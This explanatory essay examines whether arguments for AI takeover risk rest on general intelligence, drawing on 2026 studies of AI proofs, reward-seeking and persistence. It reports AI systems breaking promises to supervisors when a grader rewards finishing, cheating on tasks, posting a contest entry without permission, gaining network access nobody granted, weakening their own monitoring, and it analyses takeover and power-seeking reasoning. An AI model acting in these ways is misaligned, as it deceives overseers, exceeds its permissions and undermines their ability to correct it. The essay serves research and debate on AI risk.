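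This counts as creativity, defined as producing new and useful ideas, and it came at a point where experts had been stuck. But the new code fits into a type of proof that people had already developed. A few weeks later, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that computer scientists had long used as a working assumption. The hypothesis holds that solving a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. The model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, roughly as exp(n/√log n).

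One objection is that these results show persistence, not creativity, since a machine that tries enough combinations will eventually find something new. This has some force when a proof is a very long calculation, but less when the answer is short. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the complexity theorist Yuen (2026) listed among OpenAI's summer results an easily described "non-sofic group", a mathematical object that nobody had known to exist. Experts had missed it for reasons other than a lack of computing time.

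People have also built on AI's ideas. In May, Aaronson (2026) described how mathematicians, directly inspired by the AI's refutation of the unit distance conjecture, constructed a counterexample to another conjecture almost entirely by themselves. This reverses Tao's division of labour, because the AI supplied the inspiration and the humans did the technical work.

It can be hard to tell how much of this creativity comes from the model. In November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The company used an unreleased Claude model and its own research software, and Aaronson does not know what each contributed. OpenAI's October release had not included this problem, although Aaronson assumes that OpenAI tried it. Software that restarts a model, compares its attempts and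 discards the bad ones could supply some of the persistence and judgement that the model lacks.

In all these cases the proof could be checked soon after it was written. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* that scientific theories can take much longer to check. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The ancient Greeks rejected the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun because the nearer stars would then appear to shift during the year. They do shift, but nobody measured it until 1838.

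Patel also describes two predictions based on the same reasoning. Uranus strayed from its expected path, so astronomers inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They inferred another unseen planet from Mercury's unexpected path, but it does not exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915. When astronomers made these inferences, no automatic scorer could have rewarded the first and penalised the second.

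Scientists made progress before the decisive observations by relying on judgement that Patel thinks nobody can yet describe well enough to turn into a training signal. A model might still learn some of that judgement from scientists' writing. The proofs are therefore strong evidence of creativity in fields with quick, reliable checks, and weaker evidence of it in other fields.

### What training does to a model's aims

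Ambition is harder to observe, because a model that proves theorems may have no aim beyond finishing the task. The best evidence comes from studies of how reinforcement learning changes a model's tendencies.

Training can strengthen a trait that nobody rewards. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and succeeds 50 times. It switches to a second method in 30 of the successful attempts and in 20 of the failures, so switching appears in 50% of all attempts. If training kept only the successful attempts, switching would appear in 60% of them. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, gives the same answer:

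change in trait = covariance of reward and trait ÷ average reward = 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.10

The covariance is the share of attempts with both success and switching (0.30) minus the product of the two separate shares (0.5 × 0.5). Real training changes the trait more gradually.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on a simple artificial model whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. Traits that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and those that tended to accompany bad ones became rarer. Traits that no action showed could not change. So training should increase persistence and ambition where they accompany success, but only if some of the model's behaviour already shows them.

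Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal method for measuring how much each training pressure contributes to making a trait more common. The team tested it on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. If developers can trace an unwanted trait to a particular pressure, they can change that pressure instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

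Training may favour reward-seeking, which means doing what the grader (the automated process that scores a model's work) is expected to reward, even against the wishes of users or developers. A reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

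Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users who preferred single ones, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then tested both copies on ordinary programming tasks and compared the results. The documents gave the grader and users opposite preferences because the researchers' first attempts, which covered only one party at a time, had failed. A model that learned only what the grader liked would often infer that users liked it too.

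To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exceptions came from the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of the four tests.

They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to make the model more capable and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more, whichever party it was set against. Preferences between the other parties hardly changed. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

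In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. The researchers gave one copy of the model documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the job and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They gave the other copy documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the job finished.

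| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of these documents. It almost never did so after seeing documents about a grader that valued honesty, so its honesty seems to have depended on what it expected to be rewarded.

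The size of the effect varies between models. Training that rewarded cheating raised the preference for the grader on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 33 to 86 percentage points on one measure, but on Kimi K2.5 only from 2 to 15. The LessWrong user vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the main experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce reward-seeking, but it does not do so in every model.

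Variety in training may matter as well as the amount. A trick that works in only one kind of task is reinforced only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards helps in nearly every task. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, shows that even if an AI model rarely reasons about its reward at first, enough variety in its tasks will make that reasoning dominant. Developers also want varied training because it makes models more broadly capable, so generality and the tendency to reason about reward could grow together.

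Reward-seeking is still far from ambition, because a good mark on the current task is a modest goal. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another aim, such as avoiding changes to themselves. Their test cannot tell them apart, because both kinds do what they expect the grader to reward. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list compiled by Apollo researchers, treats current reward-seeking as probably an end in itself.

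An AI with a small aim might adopt a larger one. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that a deployed model that isn't being graded might reflect on what to pursue instead of a good grade and settle on a long-term goal. An especially ambitious task might have the same effect, or the goal might arise by chance. One case might be enough, because copies that share a memory could pass the goal on. If the chance were one in a million per copy per day, a company running a million copies should expect about one case a day.

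There is also evidence that these drives stay within limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks it could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated inventively on graded work but, like the ordinary version, refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. It did these things only when Anthropic told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

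Developers can also improve a model's tendencies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, OpenAI added a small amount of training in traits such as truthfulness and concern for human well-being to its usual programme, and the model improved on 44 of 53 tests of honesty, cheating and similar behaviour. Training on health questions alone also reduced cheating in other areas.

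Some of the most capable models now cheat the least. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports tests by the security start-up Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10% of the time. These results suggest that cheating doesn't simply rise with ability. But even at the lowest rate, an agent with 1,000 chances to cheat would take about eight of them.

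Tests like these may mislead if a model recognises them as tests. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. To its surprise, they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for ranking them.

### Practical influence

Persistence and creativity lead to influence only if other people or systems act on the results. In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. This difference would be explained if writing code had been 36% of the work behind a release and AI had made that part 2.8 times as fast, leaving the rest unchanged. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and take responsibility for it.

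Science has a similar bottleneck. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists in 2026, and about 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. This suggests that a lack of laboratories, money and staff now holds back many scientists more than a shortage of ideas does. AI may still have helped, because scientists may be testing more ideas than before while thinking of new ones even faster.

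Even a finished proof takes time to have an effect. Moshkovitz spent weeks doing almost nothing but working to understand the Unique Games proof with Khot, other specialists and GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's write-up was hard for mathematicians to read. The contest entry that OpenAI's model posted without permission spread much faster, because anyone could test the idea at once without having to trust its author. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other entrants had already seen it, and six later records cited it, reducing the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890.

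People also grant AI systems access to computers and networks and can take it away, as OpenAI showed when it paused its long-running model. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's newest models had gained access that nobody had given them in simulated company networks without active defenders.

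## Whether the case for AI risk depends on general intelligence

The usual argument for AI risk is that machines with more general intelligence than humans could take control from them. This goes further than saying that a model might gain power through one skill, such as breaking into company networks. Three of the argument's four steps seem to be about general intelligence, but each is most convincing with a different meaning of "intelligence".

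### Where the meaning changes

| Step | Most convincing meaning | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Humans dominate other species because of their general intelligence | Breadth of learning | Humans build cities and chimpanzees do not |
| 2. AI can come to exceed humans in general intelligence | Problem-solving ability | Benchmark scores, proofs and computer code |
| 3. Less intelligent beings cannot reliably control much more intelligent ones | Goal-achieving ability | Gorillas depend on human goodwill |
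| 4. If the AI's goals conflict with human interests, people could lose control of their future | None, because this step concerns aims | Studies of how training changes a model's aims |

The main gap is between steps 2 and 3. A system that beats everyone at mathematics and programming has great problem-solving ability, but the side that wins a conflict is the one better at getting its way, by any means. If the argument uses the same word for both abilities, its conclusion doesn't follow, even if every step is true.

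Using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument leads to Patel's dilemma. If it means the ability to achieve goals, step 3 is almost true by definition, but a benchmark score is weak evidence for step 2. If it means the ability to solve problems, the evidence for step 2 is excellent, but step 3 becomes doubtful, because brilliant people often work for less brilliant ones.

Defenders can close the gap by adding the premise that a system much better than people at solving problems will also have, or be able to get, whatever else it needs to prevail over them. This premise could be true of some things that success requires and false of others. For example, developers may be able to train a machine to be persistent, but training cannot give it a bank account.

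Step 1 also has a weakness. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls the comparison with other species suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI.

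### Whether a clever machine would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also object that the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence", but they identify a different pair of meanings. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 name for the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal.

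Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The claim about control concerns a mind like a human's but better, which could ask whether its goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis concerns what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. With the general meaning, the orthogonality thesis looks doubtful, because people do reconsider their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. With the instrumental meaning, the claim about control looks doubtful. AlphaGo is superhuman at Go but threatens nobody, because it evaluates only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to reason about things outside the game, such as the fact that it cannot win if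 someone turns it off.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine able to think like the general should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them to assume that the machine could think about being turned off but not about what matters.

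Their example partly weakens their argument. A general who gives up a battle to win the war changes a minor aim for the sake of a major one, without asking whether the war is worth fighting. A machine could revise its plans just as freely and never question the goal they serve.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would mean fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. The AI can think about ethics as well as anyone, but doing so does not change its goal.

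Häggström describes one kind of case in which a paperclip-maximizing AI would switch its goal to ecosystem protection. An even more powerful AI threatens to destroy it, along with every paperclip the stronger AI finds, unless it makes the switch. If it does, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips for it. The first AI agrees because this leads to more paperclips, so the switch still serves its original goal.

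His reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. All three claims are disputed, and he is sceptical that they are all true but does not rule it out. Even then, people would be safe only if the moral truth favoured their survival. He also admits that his reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending.

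That assumption matters for real systems. Developers train a language model and then try to find out what it is aiming at, rather than giving it a single goal and a formula for measuring it. In the experiments on o3, the answer depended partly on what the model believed about its grader. Häggström shows that a very intelligent system could keep a harmful goal, but not that such systems would usually have one. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They deny only that the standard argument shows a danger to humanity's existence.

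### Training for determination

Even if success depends on traits that intelligence tests miss, AI developers may be able to build those traits into their systems. AISafety.info's *Human level is not the limit*, an introductory article on AI safety, considers the view that determination or courage, rather than intelligence, limits what people achieve. It replies that the processes that make future systems more intelligent can also improve their determination, courage and "any other cognitive trait that matters".

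According to this reply, AI is no safer even if the critics are right about human success. The evidence on persistence supports this, since OpenAI's long-running model kept trying where earlier models had stopped. But the reply is about what developers can do, and it does not show that every useful trait will improve at the same pace. A trait that no scorer can recognise, such as good judgement about untested scientific theories, may lag behind.

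One reader objected that having more of a trait can hurt as well as help. A business that makes steady profits needs caution, and courage will sometimes lead it into a loss, so no machine can have as much as possible of both. Another reader answered that a machine could still be both bolder and more careful than people. If it were better at telling good risks from bad ones, it could take more of the good risks and fewer of the bad ones.

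Raymond Arnold, a contributor to LessWrong, would drop the disputed word. In *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”*, he writes that this phrase is what he means by "intelligence" when he worries about a takeover by AI. He defines its three parts:

- Relentlessness is the ability to keep making more attempts after failing, without giving up.
- Resourcefulness is the ability to seek out many potential resources and use them in non-standard ways in novel situations.
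- Creativity is the ability to look at a situation in an entirely new way that suggests whole new classes of approach.

Arnold borrowed part of the phrase from Paul Graham, who says that good startup founders are "relentlessly resourceful". Graham did not think this was the recipe for writing or painting, where the main obstacle is in the artist's own head. Arnold added "creative" because some obstacles are internal and some problems look impossible until a person finds a new way of seeing them.

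With this wording, "people succeed through persistence, not intelligence" is no longer an objection, because persistence is part of what Arnold fears. The phrase also separates two abilities that benchmarks can confuse. He points out that a system can do hard mental work without relentless creativity, by knowing a great deal and matching patterns. When he wrote, he thought language models worked this way and were actively bad at relentless creativity, and he suggested that researchers try to get intellectual work out of AI without it. His suggestion has become harder to follow, because by 2026 companies were building models for long tasks in which persistence is a selling point.

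To show why he finds the combination dangerous, Arnold uses Sable, a fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its makers train it to keep looking for new approaches to hard problems and also train it not to escape. They run it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on famous unsolved math problems. It tries new ways of thinking until it thinks in something like a new language, and then some of the alarms that watch for forbidden thoughts stop working, though Sable did not set out to avoid them. In Arnold's reading, the training to keep trying applied in every situation, but the training to stay within limits applied only in situations like those its makers had foreseen.

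When OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring, the company gave over-persistence as a possible explanation. But a system can be relentless, creative and resourceful without being ambitious. It could work that way on an hour-long task and have no further goals once the task ends.

### Why a machine would want power

Steven Pinker, whose account of human evolution gives reasoning a leading role, argues that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, since a system can be intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone. He argues that humans often have both traits because natural selection is competitive, but that an engineer could build the intelligence without the urge to compete. Carlsmith lists Pinker among the critics whose objections he aims to take into account.

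The orthogonality thesis is largely consistent with Pinker's view, because it also separates intelligence from goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom as writing that an artificial mind need not care at all about cooperation, competition or its reputation. A machine with no desire for status would be less frightening in one way, but by the same reasoning it might also have no concern for people.

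The answer to Pinker comes from a second thesis, instrumental convergence. It holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent is likely to pursue them whatever its final goal is. Häggström lists self-preservation, self-improvement and gaining resources among these goals. On this view, a machine could seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

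Grace gives an example of how scarce resources can bring harmless goals into conflict. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube. But if there is not enough energy for both projects, each has a reason to take the other's share.

She doubts, however, that this reason is usually strong enough to matter. She would like some good romance, and controlling the universe might help a little, but it would take so much effort and so many resources that it is never worth considering. Arnold gives a similar example, though he uses it to illustrate ambitious planning. Annoyed by a loud film, he wanted to make every cinema quieter and began to imagine how he would find and persuade whoever sets the volume at a large chain. Then he asked at the front desk, and the staff turned the sound down.

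A calculation shows when seizing power would be worth the cost. Suppose an agent has a modest goal, such as winning a contract, and has a 90% chance of success by ordinary means. Controlling everything would raise that to 99%, but if the attempt to take control fails, the agent loses everything. The attempt is worthwhile only if

chance of taking control × 0.99 > 0.90

so the chance has to be above about 91%. Now suppose a second agent wants as many paperclips as possible. By ordinary means it can make a million, and with control of the world's factories it could make a trillion. If it cares only about the average number it can expect, a one-in-a-million chance of taking control is enough to break even.

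Instrumental convergence is much more dangerous when a goal has no upper limit or extends far into the future. Grace notes that a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources. She adds that people rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train systems that do. Ambition is therefore a separate factor in the risk, although it can come from the kind of goal a system has, without any desire to dominate.

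An opponent could reply that taking control gets easier as a system becomes more capable. If the agent with the modest goal had a 95% chance of success, it too would gain by trying. Grace accepts that taking over would be easier for an AI than for her, but asks whether it would be so much easier that an absurd plan becomes the best one. Nobody has measured how much easier it would be. The same calculation suggests that people can make an attempt less attractive to an AI by improving its prospects without a takeover, as well as by blocking its way to power.

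*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* raises a different doubt, that some writers treat a hostile AI as likely when their arguments show only that it is possible. Those arguments hold that any goal could go with any level of intelligence. To estimate the risk, researchers need to know which goals training tends to produce. Experiments on reward-seeking have so far found some unwelcome goals, but mostly short-term ones.

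### What people can withhold and what they hand over

Training cannot give a machine legal rights, a reputation or money, because these depend on other people. Grace imagines a world full of superhuman AI systems that own no property, cannot vote, are widely distrusted and earn money only for their owners. They contribute more to technology than the best human scientists, but anyone can buy the results, so the systems gain little advantage over the rest of society.

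AI systems would still have some means of acting. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even a system confined to a sealed computer can affect the world through the people who operate it. With internet access it can do much more, as human hackers do, and the head of an organisation can now do the whole job remotely. A system without robots could pay people to carry out tasks, influence leaders in secret or break into critical infrastructure. The distrusted systems Grace describes are also gifted speakers, and there is a constant risk that people will be moved by their claims to be an oppressed minority and willingly give them power.

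Carlsmith warns against assuming that such attempts would succeed. Whether hacking works depends on how good the defences are at the time. Some research needs laboratories, workers and experiments, which are hard to hide. New computer chips come from factories that cost billions of dollars. A system better than the best individual workers may still be worse than the best human organisations, which will have AI systems of their own.

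He thinks people might also hand over the power themselves. Suppose scientists created chimpanzees much cleverer than humans, kept them in a laboratory, and rewarded them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, find cures for cancer and plan winning election campaigns. They don't care about helping people, and they would seize power if that brought them more food and entertainment. When a new pandemic arrives, people face strong pressure to let them design the vaccine. A politician who refuses their advice loses to one who takes it, and a company that refuses it falls behind its competitors. Each step gives the chimpanzees a little more influence, and eventually some of them can get more food and entertainment by taking power.

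This partly closes the gap between the ability to solve problems and the ability to achieve goals, because people turn the chimpanzees' skill into influence for them, even if the chimpanzees aren't cunning. For example, OpenAI restored some access to its long-running model after pausing it.

Grace argues that employers have good reason to choose people with ordinary AI tools over a goal-directed AI that is only slightly better, because they understand people's behaviour better. A bank might turn down a system that makes 2% more profit and accept one that makes 50% more. So the pressure to hand over influence should grow with the AI's lead over people, which depends on how much better than humans anyone can be at the task. She gives the example of forks, which are already about as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only a little.

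### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith uses "intelligence" only as a loose name for abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He says very little rests on the term and invites readers who dislike it to use the list instead. His argument concerns systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
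- Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans towards objectives on the basis of a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that the model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

AlphaGo plans, but it models only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request does not count as a planner unless it uses the plan to pursue its own objective. Breadth matters less in Carlsmith's version of the argument than in Bostrom's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom as saying that the profound issues arise only with machines general enough to replace humans "across the board". Under Carlsmith's criteria, a machine that is superhuman at hacking and persuasion but very bad at cooking could qualify.

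The six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it, are that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build such systems at an acceptable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in harmful ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
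5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021 Carlsmith estimated that the first premise had about a 65% chance of being true and that all six had about a 5% chance of being true together. This implies that, if the first is true, the other five have about an 8% chance of all being true (0.05 ÷ 0.65). By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

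Grace's doubt that seizing power is worthwhile bears on the argument's fourth premise. Withholding rights and money from AI systems bears mainly on the fifth. The story of the chimpanzees supports the second. Someone who thinks intelligence explains little about individual success could accept the first premise and still reject the fifth.

Carlsmith adds that the most powerful human actors have been countries, companies and other groups with technology, not individuals working alone. He says his starting picture, in which intelligent agents are a powerful force and building more intelligent ones is playing with fire, might mislead about this and about how much of human dominance comes from culture and technology. He also allows that the picture may depend on AI replacing human thinking more completely than his "advanced capability" requires. But he points out that AI systems could form groups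 and build technology too.

Grace uses companies to challenge the argument for AI risk. Companies pursue goals, can do far more than any one person, and do not quite share human values, so the same reasoning seems to show that they will destroy humanity, which few people expect. Carlsmith's caveat suggests a possible answer. Companies consist of people, who limit what a company can do and bring their own values to its decisions, whereas a company staffed entirely by machines would lack both restraints. Grace anticipates this reply and says that the argument for AI risk should then include this difference explicitly. Her demand is fair, and meeting it would add a testable claim to the argument, that the danger grows as organisations replace their staff with AI.

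### Intelligence, goals and means of acting

Bengio and colleagues divide an agent's power to act into three parts. Intelligence covers knowledge and reasoning, which makes it close to problem-solving ability. Goal-directedness is a drive towards some outcomes over others. Affordances are the actions open to the agent. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. A chess program has the goal of winning, but its intelligence and affordances are narrow.

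Yoshua Bengio and his coauthors argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to be dangerous in the ways they describe, so removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate probabilities without trying to bring anything about. As an extra precaution, they would restrict two of the three, so that the system would be intelligent but have no goals and could do nothing except give probabilities.

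The usual argument uses one word for both intelligence and the power to get results, so it gives little reason to hope that a developer could increase one while limiting the other. Once the two are distinguished, a developer could in principle do so, but they are not fully independent. Bengio and colleagues note that skill at persuasion or hacking opens up more actions, so raising intelligence can also increase affordances. They also warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by supplying a goal and the means of acting. The user would repeatedly ask what an agent would do to reach the goal, carry out each answer and report what happened.

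### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by what it does, namely predicting and steering, rather than by its parts. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they give a narrow example of each. The stock market predicts company share prices better than almost any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate.

They divide the work this way because people can score prediction objectively. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue. If the score is the probability given to what happens, an honest forecast averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but a forecast of 100% averages 0.8, so the forecaster can raise the average by exaggerating. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast has the highest average. In base 2, it averages −0.72, compared with −0.92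 for a forecast of 95% and −0.85 for a forecast of 60%. Developers train language models with this kind of score.

Steering has no score for the choice of destination, which restates the orthogonality thesis. The definition therefore doesn't determine whether a system's goals will be ambitious or modest.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case for AI risk also needs a claim about the goals AIs will have. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), they say that powerful AIs will probably pursue their own goals stubbornly, because stubbornness is useful for many tasks. They say that their case needs no complex theory of intelligence, only simple claims, such as that AI will probably acquire whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* compares the danger to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the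 chemistry. The comparison is a fair reply to people who think a vague word makes a danger unreal. But it doesn't help to judge how likely the danger is, which depends on whether machines will have the goals and the means as well as the ability.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that anyone can build a superintelligence that only predicts. They argue that predicting the physical world well may require new theories, which require experiments, and somebody has to plan those experiments and change course when the equipment fails. Even choosing what to think about next is a kind of steering. Bengio and colleagues argue instead that a system can design good experiments by calculating probabilities, without wanting any particular result. Removing a system's goals would make it much less useful if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, but only a little less useful if Bengio and colleagues are.

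*Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, a 2025 column in the Indian business newspaper Mint, accepts the division into prediction and steering but describes language models as remarkable predictors that struggle with steering. It calls anticipation without the ability to act "intelligence in a cage". In 2026, AI agents weakened the point about steering by finding their way through simulated company networks and out of test environments. The image of the cage also combines two problems that Bengio and colleagues separate. A system may be bad at choosing actions, or it may be good at choosing them but have few available. Access to more computers, money and people would make much more difference to the second kind of system.
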